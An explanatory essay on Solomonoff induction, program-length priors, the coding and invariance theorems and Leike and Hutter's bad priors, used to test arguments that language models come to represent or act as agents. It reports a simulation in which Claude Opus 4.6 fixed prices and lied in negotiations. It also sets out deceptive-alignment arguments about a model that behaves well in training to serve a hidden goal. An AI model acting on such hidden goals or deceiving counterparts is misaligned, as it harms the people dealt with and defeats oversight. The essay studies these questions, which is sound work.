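# Solomonoff induction, the simplicity prior and what they imply about learned models

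## The argument from simplicity and the terms it uses

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Shorter programs start with more weight, and weight then shifts towards the programs that predict the data best. No real computer can carry out the method, because it would have to run every possible program. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction written as a dialogue, compares the method with Claude Shannon's 1950 recipe for perfect chess. That recipe also needed unlimited computing power, but it showed what a practical chess program would be approximating.

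Some AI researchers draw conclusions from this ideal about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Training such a model also seems to favour simple fits to the data, which is mostly text that people wrote. So, they argue, the model will come to represent the people behind the text, and may come to behave like someone with goals. The argument's terms come from probability theory and machine learning, where some of them, especially "simple", have a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech.

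### Programs as hypotheses

A program can serve as a hypothesis if it makes predictions. Arbital's version uses programs that read a sequence of bits (ones and zeros) and return a probability that the next bit will be a one. Text, sound and video can all be encoded in bits, so such a program could in principle predict any of them.

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule fixes how the data should change it. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

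P(hypothesis | data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) ÷ P(data)

P(data) is the sum of the products over all the hypotheses. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data.

Arbital works through a small case. Someone draws balls from a barrel, and the first two come out green, then white. There are three hypotheses about the barrel:

- **Unknown mix.** The barrel yields the two colours in some unknown proportion, with every proportion equally likely at the start. Green has probability 1/2 on the first draw. After one green ball, white has probability 1/3 on the second. Together that makes 1/6.
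- **Ten of each.** The barrel holds ten green and ten white balls. The probability of green then white is 10/20 × 10/19, or about 1/4.
- **Alternating.** The colours take turns. Only the first draw is uncertain, so the probability is 1/2.

Suppose the reasoner started with odds of 3 to 2 to 1 in favour of the unknown mix, or priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the two draws under that hypothesis gives 1/12 in all three cases, so after the draws each hypothesis has a probability of 1/3.

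The reasoner can predict the third ball by averaging the three hypotheses instead of picking one. Green has probability 1/2 under both the unknown mix and the ten-of-each hypothesis, and probability 1 under the alternating hypothesis, so the average is 2/3. The probability of the alternating hypothesis then rises to 1/2 if the ball is green and drops to zero if it is white. Solomonoff induction is the same procedure with all programs in place of the three hypotheses.

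The odds of 3 to 2 to 1 came from nowhere in particular, and this is the gap that Solomonoff's proposal fills. Count the bits it takes to write the program down, and set its prior to one half raised to that number. There are 32 strings of five bits, so a five-bit program gets 1/32. A 16-bit program gets 1/65,536. Every extra bit halves the weight. (The count depends on the programming language, which is a difficulty of its own.)

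Bits also measure how badly a prediction went. The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that it gave to what happened: an event with predicted probability 1/2 costs one bit, one with 1/4 costs two bits, one with 1/8 costs three. The same conversion works for priors, and then the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes an addition. For the barrel it looks like this:

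| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of green, then white | Prior in bits | Log loss in bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| Ten of each | 1/3 | about 1/4 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Alternating | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2.58 | 1.00 | 3.58 |

The hypothesis with the smallest total has the highest posterior, and here all three tie. When the prior comes from program length, the "prior in bits" is the length of the program. One program predicts some data "in fewer bits overall" than another if its length plus its log loss is smaller. A longer program can therefore have the smaller total if it predicts well enough. If it is 1,000 bits longer than another program but its log loss is one bit lower on every page of text, the two totals are equal after 1,000 pages, and the longer program has the smaller total after that.

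Program length depends little on how many things a hypothesis mentions. Arbital describes a dispute in astronomy over whether certain hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies. Critics objected that this would vastly increase the number of stars and so violate Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. The objection fails if simplicity is measured by program length, because a program that already has rules for stars and galaxies needs few extra bits to produce many more of them. Program length also doesn't track how hard a hypothesis is for people to understand, since the equations of physics take years to learn but can be written in relatively little code.

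### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, the network receives the beginning of a document, such as a novel or a piece of code, and assigns probabilities to what comes next. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Training repeats these steps over an enormous body of text to reduce log loss, the measure used in the table.

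Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the standard name "base model" for a network that has gone through only this phase. They stress how much a good prediction can require. A network needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and some grasp of the characters to continue a story. In one of their examples, which a Claude base model completed, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. In the completion, David writes her a lukewarm reference and her chances fade. To write that ending, the network had to keep track of what Linda believed, what David wanted and how the two differed.

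An agent model is an internal representation of this sort that covers the beliefs and goals of whoever writes or speaks in a text. A persona is a character that the network can simulate using an agent model. The character can be fictional or real, since continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama.

A base model can already serve as a rough chatbot. If a developer gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation of the assistant's part is a helpful answer, though the network is still only predicting text. Developers then add post-training, a further phase on dialogues between a user and "the Assistant", in which they adjust the weights to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Marks and colleagues distinguish two things that people conflate in everyday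 talk: the Assistant, a character in the dialogue, and the AI assistant, the whole system that produces the character's lines.

### The five steps

With these terms the argument from simplicity goes as follows.

1. Shorter programs deserve more prior weight than longer ones.
2. People wrote human text, so programs that model people predict it in fewer bits overall than programs that don't.
3. Training a neural network also favours simple fits to the data.
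4. So trained language models represent agents.
5. So trained language models behave as agents.

Step 1 is a rule for what an ideal reasoner ought to believe before seeing evidence. Its meaning does not depend on neural networks.

Step 2 is a claim about text, and it fits well with the account of how text arises in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). In that account, a population contains agents with various beliefs and desires. Each agent forms an intention to communicate something, in keeping with its current beliefs and desires, and chooses words that follow from the intention. If documents arise this way, the words in each one are coherent because one mind produced them, and a predictor that infers something about that mind can anticipate the words. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few documents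 in the training data express this belief, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model still has to guess what else a person who held it would be likely to think. In terms of bits, the idea is that including a general account of how people think lengthens a program once, then saves a few bits on every page that people wrote.

Step 3 is an empirical claim about machines. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on new data. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrates this in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Either colour or shape would work as the rule during training, but swapping the colours afterwards shows that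 the network learned colour. Hubinger describes two views of training. In the first, training always finds the simplest model that fits the data, meaning the one whose weights carry out the algorithm with the shortest code. In the second, the outcome depends on the particular route that training happened to take. Hubinger leans towards the first view, but only slightly.

Steps 1 and 3 sound alike, but someone could accept either without the other. For example, a philosopher may hold that short programs deserve more belief but doubt that gradient descent finds anything like them, and an engineer may measure a bias towards simple functions in networks without having a view on how an ideal reasoner should set its priors. Step 4 depends on both step 2 and step 3. If programs that model people are the simple way to fit human text, and training finds simple fits, then the trained network should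 contain models of people. It doesn't follow that the network has one fixed set of beliefs. On Andreas's account, a model starts with no commitment to particular beliefs, and the text so far narrows down what a hypothetical author of that text would believe and want.

### Two meanings of "the model is agentic"

Step 5 is ambiguous. Marks and colleagues define agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of one's actions, and acting to bring about the outcomes one prefers. They mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was tasked with maximizing a business's profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. This looks like agency, but there are two quite different accounts of whose agency it is.

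On one reading, the model simulates a character with goals. The Assistant, or some hard-nosed version of it, wants profit as David wants the job, and the network works out what such a character would do next. The network itself has no preference about the result. Marks and colleagues compare the network, on this view, to an operating system or to a simulation engine with a person inside. One would then predict what the system will do by studying the character.

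On the other reading, called non-persona agency, the model has goals of its own and plays the character as a part. An actor playing Hamlet could add a speech in favour of higher pay for actors, and the audience could not have predicted it by studying Hamlet. A network with its own goals could likewise change the Assistant's behaviour to serve them. Unlike the actor, the network might have nothing like a human psychology. The usual image for this view is the shoggoth, a tentacled creature from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

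If all the agency belongs to the character, developers can make a system safe mostly by giving the character good intentions. A well-meaning character guarantees much less if some of the agency belongs to the network.

Evidence for step 4 does not by itself support either reading. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a network that tracks Linda's wish for the job. This tells them something about how the network predicts a story about Linda, but the network represents her goal and still writes a story in which she doesn't get the job. To support the reading that a character has the goals, researchers would also have to show that the system's behaviour follows the goals of the character it is voicing, over many steps and in new situations. To support the reading that the model has goals of its own, they would have to find a goal that persists when the characters change, or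 one that distorts what the characters do.

People who reason from simplicity disagree about whether it favours models with goals of their own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that the simplest programs that predict well would tend to be goal-directed reasoners, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the related worry that agents inside such programs would try to influence the predictions. Hubinger applies simplicity to trained networks and concludes that it favours a model that has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training only to serve that goal. Marks and colleagues also argue from simplicity, but conclude that a network that can already simulate characters has little need to develop a separate agency from scratch, because it can easily fit its post-training by reusing that ability for the Assistant.

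## Computing the Solomonoff prior and updating it

All of these arguments rest on the idea that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, and the Solomonoff prior is an exact form of that idea. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described four models of prediction. In one of them, the probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) print it. He wrote in the abstract that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied a rigorous version in 1970 and 1971.

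If every string of bits counts as a program, the weights of the five-bit strings alone add up to 1, which leaves no probability for strings of other lengths, and the total over all lengths is infinite. In a 1960 report, Solomonoff corrected this by shrinking the weights a little more for every extra bit, as Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Levin's version needs no such correction because of the kind of machine it uses.

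### Coin tosses as programs

The machine, called a monotone machine, reads its program and prints its output one bit at a time. It can't reread its input or erase what it has printed.

Now feed it coin tosses. Whenever the machine asks for another bit of program, toss a fair coin and enter a one for heads or a zero for tails. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(-n), so

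M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal for x if the machine has printed x by the time it has read the whole program, but would not have without the last bit. Without this condition, the sum would count the same tosses repeatedly. Suppose the program 0110 makes the machine print x. Then 01100 and 01101 do too, since the machine prints x before it reaches the fifth bit. Their weights of 1/32 each would add 1/16 to the 1/16 from 0110, and the four six-bit extensions would add another 1/16.

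Under this condition, no minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so a run of coin tosses can start with at most one of them. The minimal programs are therefore mutually exclusive outcomes, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. This is a special case of Kraft's inequality: if no string in a set is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(-length) over the set is at most 1.

### A probability that leaks

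For an ordinary probability, the chance of x followed by a zero and the chance of x followed by a one add up to the chance of x. For M they add up to less:

M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x)

The missing part belongs to programs that print x and then run forever without printing more. A function that allows such a shortfall is called a semi-measure.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that the leak never closes completely. Any program that prints x, and perhaps more, can be made to print only x by putting an instruction in front of it that stops the output after a given number of bits, with that number set to the length of x. The new program is longer only by the instruction and the number. So programs that stop at x always hold a minimum share of M(x), which depends on how many bits it takes to write down the length of x.

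Solomonoff never liked this leak of probability. Gács and Vitányi describe a long technical argument in which he pressed Levin and Robert Solovay to rescale M into a proper probability. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), he still rescaled it, dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum at every step. Others prefer to interpret the leak as the chance that the sequence ends, perhaps because the universe ends. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, objects in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that if bits can encode anything, they can also encode the end of the universe, so a leak shouldn't be needed to represent it.

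One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(-length) for each one that prints x. The estimate never falls, but no general procedure can determine how far it is below M(x), so M is uncomputable.

### From the prior to a prediction

To predict the next bit after data x, divide one value of M by another:

probability that b comes next = M(xb) ÷ M(x)

This is Bayes' rule in a very plain form. A program that has printed something other than the data drops out. All the other programs keep the weight they had, and the prediction is the share of that weight whose next printed bit is b. (Because of the leak, the shares for zero and one add up to slightly less than 1.)

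The programs in the barrel example returned probabilities, whereas these programs print bits. The two pictures turn out to be the same. Every working program for the universal machine has two parts: a header, which specifies some other machine, and then the input for that machine. If the input consists of coin tosses, the specified machine can use them as its own source of chance. A header might specify a machine that copies its input straight to the output, for example, and with random input this machine behaves like a fair coin. Grouping all programs by their headers gives

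M(x) = the sum, over all headers h, of 2^(-length of h) × P_h(x)

where P_h(x) is the probability that the machine specified by h prints x when its input is random. This is a weighted mixture of predictors, just like the average over the three hypotheses about the barrel. The weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, because no header is the beginning of another.

Mathematicians had long known that the program sum and the weighted mixture agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved something stronger. Every prior built from a universal machine is exactly a mixture of all the predictors of this kind. Conversely, any such mixture is the prior of some universal machine, provided that one can approximate its weights from below. (Both statements leave out the empty string.)

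### A worked example: 0101010101

Suppose that the data so far are 0101010101 and that there are only three hypotheses:

- **Fair coin.** Every bit is random. The header has 5 bits.
- **Alternate for ever.** The program has 10 bits.
- **Alternate for ten bits, then print ones.** The program has 16 bits.

The lengths are invented, but a rule with a switch in it plausibly takes longer to write down than a rule without one.

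"Alternate for ever" and "alternate, then ones" both print the data exactly, so they keep their full weights of 1/1,024 and 1/65,536. The ten-bit string has probability 1/1,024 under the coin hypothesis, so the coin's weight falls from 1/32 to 1/32,768. The program sum gives the same number, because the coin's minimal program for these data is 15 bits long: the five-bit header followed by the ten data bits. The weights of "alternate for ever", the coin, and "alternate, then ones" are therefore in the ratio 64 : 2 : 1.

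"Alternate for ever" predicts a zero next, so its full weight of 64 counts toward zero. The coin gives zero a probability of one half, so it adds 1 of its 2. "Alternate-then-ones" predicts a one and adds nothing. The total weight is 67, so the next bit is zero with probability 65/67, or about 97%.

The table shows how the weights got there.

| Bits seen | Fair coin | Alternate for ever | Alternate, then ones | Probability that the next bit continues the alternation |
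|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 64 | 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | 1 | 97% |

The coin starts with far more weight than "alternate for ever" because its header is so short. Each bit then halves the coin's weight, and after five bits "alternate for ever" has caught up.

If the eleventh bit is a one, "alternate for ever" is ruled out. The coin's weight falls from 2 to 1, while the weight of "alternate-then-ones" stays at 1, so each now has a probability of 1/2. The probability of "alternate-then-ones" was 1.5% before this bit. The twelfth bit is then a one with probability 3/4.

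The real sum runs over all programs, including one that switches to ones after eleven bits, one that switches after twelve, and so on. Levin, in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971, translated in 2010), worked out how such programs affect the prediction in the similar case of n zeros in a row. The probability that a one comes next is typically about 1/n, up to a factor that grows much more slowly than n. Counting bits gives roughly the same result. A program that prints n zeros and then a one has to contain n in some form, which usually takes about log2 n bits, and 2^(-log2 n) is 1/n.

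Levin applied this to the old puzzle about the sunrise. If the Sun has risen every day for 10,000 years, the calculated chance that it won't rise tomorrow is about 1 in 3,650,000. He added that this figure would hold only if those sunrises were all we knew about the Sun.

### Why the simplest program doesn't simply win

Solomonoff induction predicts with a sum over all programs that fit the data, though it is often summarized as finding the simplest such program and predicting with that one. Solomonoff's 1960 report came close to this summary, since it set the probability of a sequence by its shortest description alone. Gács and Vitányi point out that every probability is then a power of two. A predictor should be able to arrive at other values, such as 1/3, and the sum over all programs allows this. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, describes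 the sum as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation consistent with the observations.

In the worked example, "alternate for ever" is 64 times as probable as "alternate-then-ones", just as it was before the first bit. Both programs have printed the same ten bits, so the evidence has not changed the ratio between their probabilities. The same would be true of two programs that agreed for a million bits.

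Many longer programs can also outweigh a shorter one together. Suppose the shortest program that fits some data is 100 bits long and prints a zero next, while 2,048 different programs of 110 bits also fit and print a one next. Each longer program has 1/1,024 of the weight of the shortest, so together they have twice its weight. If no other programs matter, the next bit is a one with probability 2/3.

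How far can this go? The coding theorem answers the question for a slightly different prior, which concerns finite strings instead of sequences that continue. Here the machine prints a string and halts, and no halting program is the beginning of another. Let m(x) be the probability that coin tosses make the machine print exactly x and halt. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that does this. Then

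−log2 m(x) = K(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x

The shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(-K(x)). More surprisingly, all the longer programs together can raise the total only by a fixed factor, whatever x is. If a great many long programs print x, that fact can be used to describe x briefly. A single program can run all the others in parallel, tally the weight of the programs that print each string, and assign short codewords to the strings with large tallies. Kraft's inequality ensures that there are enough codewords. A description of x then needs only its codeword, which has about −log2 m(x) bits, and the tallying program, whose length is the same for every x.

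For M itself, the known link is looser. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi give the relation as

Km(x) − 2 log2 Km(x) ≤ −log2 M(x) ≤ Km(x)

If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, −log2 M(x) lies between about 980 and 1,000. The relation therefore allows all the programs together to have up to a million times the weight of the shortest one, though it doesn't imply that they do.

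Weighing hypotheses instead of strings adds a further complication, because many different programs can implement the same predictor. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang notes that the proof of the coding theorem depends on being able to check that a program has printed x, but no general procedure can check that two programs agree on every input. Lang therefore suspects, but has not proved, that the theorem fails for hypotheses, and that a hypothesis can be probable because a huge number of long programs implement it, even if no short one does. His example is physical laws that can be written in a great many coordinate systems. If he is right, comparing the shortest program that models people with the shortest one that doesn't may not show which kind of explanation has more total weight.

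### The most that the mixture can lose

The main guarantee that the mixture predicts well has a three-line proof. Let P be any predictor in the mixture, and let w be its weight.

1. M(x) ≥ w × P(x), because w × P(x) is one term of the sum that makes up M(x), and no term is negative.
2. −log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) − log2 w, by taking logarithms and changing the sign.
3. So the total log loss of the mixture is at most the total log loss of P, plus −log2 w.

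The last line holds because the log losses on successive bits add up to the negative logarithm of the whole string's probability. The mixture's regret is its log loss minus P's, so the result is a regret bound.

If a predictor takes 1,000 bits to specify, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 1,000 bits higher than the predictor's, however long the data. Over a text of a million bits, that is at most a thousandth of a bit of extra loss per bit of text. The bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent to make prediction hard.

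In the worked example, the three hypotheses together gave the ten bits a probability of 67/65,536, a log loss of 9.93 bits. The hypothesis "alternate for ever" had no log loss on these data, and its weight means the combined loss can exceed its own by at most 10 bits, so the bound holds by about 0.07 bits.

The inequality in line 1 is called dominance, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) includes a current statement of it. The proof's only requirement for the weights is that w is greater than zero. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to doubt that the theory supports Occam's razor. He argues that the predictions are reliable because the mixture dominates every predictor in it, and that it isn't clear what the preference for short programs adds. He also points out that a biased coin can generate the same family of priors, in which case a program's probability no longer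 depends only on its length.

This seems right about the guarantee, but the weights do determine the size of the regret bound for each predictor. A prior that favoured one particular 1,000-bit predictor could lower its bound from 1,000 bits to 20. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, that prior would have to give other predictors less weight, which would raise their bounds. Favouring shorter programs is one way to distribute the weight. The regret bound gives no reason to think that the world is more likely to follow short programs than long ones, so step 1 in that stronger sense needs a separate argument.

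### Convergence on the true probabilities

Solomonoff proved a second guarantee in 1978. This one does make an assumption about the source of the data: some computable rule gives the probability of each bit, given the bits before it. The rule may be deterministic or involve chance. Let p be the probability that the mixture gives to a one on some bit, and q the probability that the source gives to it. Then, on average over the sequences that the source could produce,

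the sum of (p − q)² over all bits, without end, is at most about (K × ln 2) ÷ 2

where K is the length of the shortest program for the source and ln 2 is about 0.69. This is Solomonoff's figure for his rescaled prior. Péter Gács later showed that the theorem also holds without rescaling, though with a larger constant.

The limit on the squared errors follows from the regret bound. If the mixture assigns the next bit probability p of being 1 and the source assigns it q, the mixture's expected log loss on that bit exceeds the source's by at least 2(p − q)² ÷ ln 2 bits. The regret bound limits the sum of these excesses to about K bits, so the squared errors add up to at most about K(ln 2) ÷ 2.

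For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most about 347. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 34,700 over an infinite sequence of bits.

Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The mixture's probability for a one approaches 1/2 on the odd-numbered bits, the best any predictor could do, and its probability for the correct digit of π approaches 1 on the even-numbered bits. The mixture needs no advance information that the sequence has two parts. If no computable rule generates the data, the theorem gives no limit, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether everything we might want to predict comes from such a rule.

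### When the errors fall, and what they cost

Solomonoff also concluded from the theorem that the error on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data, since the total error stays below a fixed limit however many bits there are. Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected error must decline smoothly. A limit on the total allows a very uneven decline. For example, the mixture could be off by 1/2 on the tenth, thousandth, millionth and billionth bits and exactly right on all the others. The squared errors would add up to 1, and a limit of 347 would leave room for more than a thousand further errors of the same size, at any point in the sequence.

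Solomonoff described a case in which large errors return. Someone asks a system many questions about algebra until its answers are nearly always good, then switches to linguistics. He attributed the new errors to the length of the source's description, K. A source that can answer questions on both subjects takes more bits to describe than one limited to algebra. The larger K allows more total error, and much of it comes after the switch.

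The explanation is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't help someone who is still in the algebra phase. The limit depends on K for the actual source, and the observer doesn't know the source. Solomonoff accepted that this uncertainty is unavoidable. The mixture can predict well for a long time either because it has already learned a simple source or because the difficult part of a complicated source hasn't started, so the observer can't work out how much error is still to come.

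The bounds also weight every bit of log loss equally, however important the error. If the mixture gives a probability of 1/1,024 to something that then happens, the log loss is ten bits, whether the record concerns the colour of a patient's socks or a fatal allergy to penicillin. A total of 1,000 bits is negligible when averaged over a large collection of medical records, but it allows a hundred errors of this size, all of which could be about allergies.

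The data also don't reduce a program's weight until it makes its first wrong prediction. Alternate-then-ones kept its full weight through ten correct bits, and so does any other program that predicts perfectly until some late point, including one that then deviates on purpose.

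## Choosing a description language and a charge for running time

Until a program makes a wrong prediction, its prior is the only reason to give it less weight. The prior depends on the program's length in bits, which may differ from one programming language to another.

The example with 0101010101 used a language in which "alternate for ever" takes 10 bits and "alternate, then ones" takes 16. Another language might reverse these lengths, perhaps because it has a built-in instruction for alternating ten times and then switching to ones. If the fair coin's header still has 5 bits, then after ten bits of data the weights of "alternate for ever", the coin, and "alternate, then ones" are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 64. The next bit is a zero with probability 2/67, or about 3%, compared with 97% in the original language.

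Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls the two kinds of language "natural" and "gruesome". "Gruesome" alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler to us, but "all emeralds are grue" would be the shorter hypothesis for someone whose basic colour words included "grue".

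A language can give short programs to only a limited number of grue-like hypotheses, which follow one pattern and then switch to another. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can have ten-bit programs. The data will soon refute a hypothesis that switches after the tenth bit. But if a language had a short program for "alternate for a billion bits, then print ones", the data would not correct it for a billion bits.

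### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The standard defence of program length is the invariance theorem. Take two universal machines, U and V. Because U can run any program, it can run a translator: a program that reads instructions written for V and carries them out. Put the translator in front of any program for V, and the result is a program for U. If the translator has c bits, then for every string x

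K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities measured on the two machines. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The same argument applies to the priors: the prior of U gives every string at least 2^(-c) times the probability that the prior of V gives it.

The constant c does not depend on x, so it matters less as the data grow. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, the total loss of the mixture for U is at most 10,000 bits higher than that of the mixture for V. Over a billion bits of text, the difference averages at most 0.00001 bits of loss per bit of text.

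For a single hypothesis, though, a 10,000-bit translator allows the prior weight to differ between the two languages by a factor of up to 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Changing the language can also lengthen the description of one hypothesis and shorten that of another, so if the translator in each direction is 10,000 bits long, the odds between the two hypotheses can change by a factor of up to 2^20,000.

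Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether the machines or the data are chosen first. If two machines are fixed first, their complexities per bit converge as the data grow longer, but if the data are fixed first, the machines can be picked so that the two complexities differ by any amount. People who argue about whether a particular explanation is simple are in the second case, since they already know which explanations they want to compare.

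The error guarantee has the same weakness. On a sequence with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. But a valid universal machine may have no programs shorter than a million bits, and the bound is then at least about a million errors.

### A language with a word for people

A small change to a description language can make agentic explanations, which trace data to something with beliefs and goals, very short. Suppose, with invented figures, that in some plain language a general account of how people think takes 50,000 bits, and specifying what one particular person wants takes another 200. A rival program that uses only statistics about words takes 30,000 bits. The agentic program is 50,200 bits long, so the prior gives the statistical program 2^20,200 times as much weight.

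In a second language, if a program begins with a zero, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program in the plain language. If it begins with a one, the machine treats the rest as a description of X in "person who wants X". The agentic program is now 201 bits long and the statistical one is 30,001, so the prior favours the agentic program by a factor of 2^29,800.

The invariance theorem allows this. Translating a program from the plain language into the new one adds a single bit, the zero at the front. Translating back can add about 50,000 bits, because the program then has to specify what a person is. English resembles the new language. "She wants the job" is a short description only for a listener who already knows what wanting is. An explanation that is short in English may therefore need a long program in the plain language, and anyone who calls it simple needs to count the bits that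 the listener supplied.

Enough data can resolve this particular disagreement. If the agentic program saves one bit per page, it catches up in the plain language after 20,200 pages, which is far less text than language models train on. From then on, it is ahead in both languages.

When two explanations predict the same text, however, no amount of that text will change the odds between them. Suppose one program models a writer who wants to help, and another models a writer who wants power and behaves helpfully for now. As long as they give the same probabilities to every page, the description language alone determines which is more probable, for example by having a short word for one of the characters.

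### Languages that trap an agent

A bad choice of description language can do permanent damage to an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI uses a universal prior over environments and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like those for Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictions.

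Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It gives almost all its weight to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining small share ε.

With ε at 0.001, the punishing environment has a probability of about 99.9%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that deviates from the policy can expect a reward of less than 0.001. If the agent expects more than that from following the policy, it follows it. While it does, both environments give the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights never change and the agent never learns that deviating would go unpunished.

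A dogmatic prior can make an agent do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior keeps to the policy and earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior". Its machine scrambles the agent's first m actions with m random bits before they reach the environment, so the agent's choices in those steps make no difference. An agent that cares only about the first m steps then has no reason to prefer one action to another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", under which a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time takes no actions.

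Requiring short translators to and from some reference machine would not reliably exclude such machines. The dogmatic machine needs only ten bits to run ordinary programs when ε is 0.001. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which is also short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter also object that this requirement just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. They mention an attempt by Markus Müller to avoid choosing one. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that none exists.

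Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually performs well on average whichever machine its prior uses, but its exploration requires actions that it knows are probably very harmful.

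A program that only predicts a fixed body of text avoids this trap, because its predictions don't affect what text comes next. Even AIXI predicts sequences well if its horizon is only one step, since later punishment then doesn't affect its choices. The dogmatic prior still resembles the case of the two helpful writers, because in both the hypotheses differ only about situations that the data do not cover, so the data leave the prior's initial preference between them unchanged.

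### Putnam's diagonal argument

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so anyone who wants to use it needs a substitute that a computer can run. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that limits every such substitute. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to find formal rules for learning from evidence. Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can do both.

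The proof gives a recipe for a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor:

1. Write a zero.
2. Run the predictor on the bits so far to get its probability that the next bit is a one.
3. If this probability is below 1/2, write a one. Otherwise write a zero.
4. Go back to step 2.

The predictor can be the "unknown mix" hypothesis from the barrel, with zeros and ones in place of green and white balls. It gives a one the probability (ones so far + 1) ÷ (bits so far + 2). The recipe then goes like this:

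| Bits so far | Predicted probability of a one | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

This predictor fails on a sequence that simply alternates between zeros and ones, because it only counts how many of each have appeared and doesn't use their order.

From the second bit on, the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is at least one bit each time, so its total loss grows without limit. The sequence is computable because every step of the recipe is, so a program can follow the recipe and predict the sequence with no loss. The predictor is therefore not universal, since a universal mixture's total loss would exceed that program's by at most a fixed number of bits.

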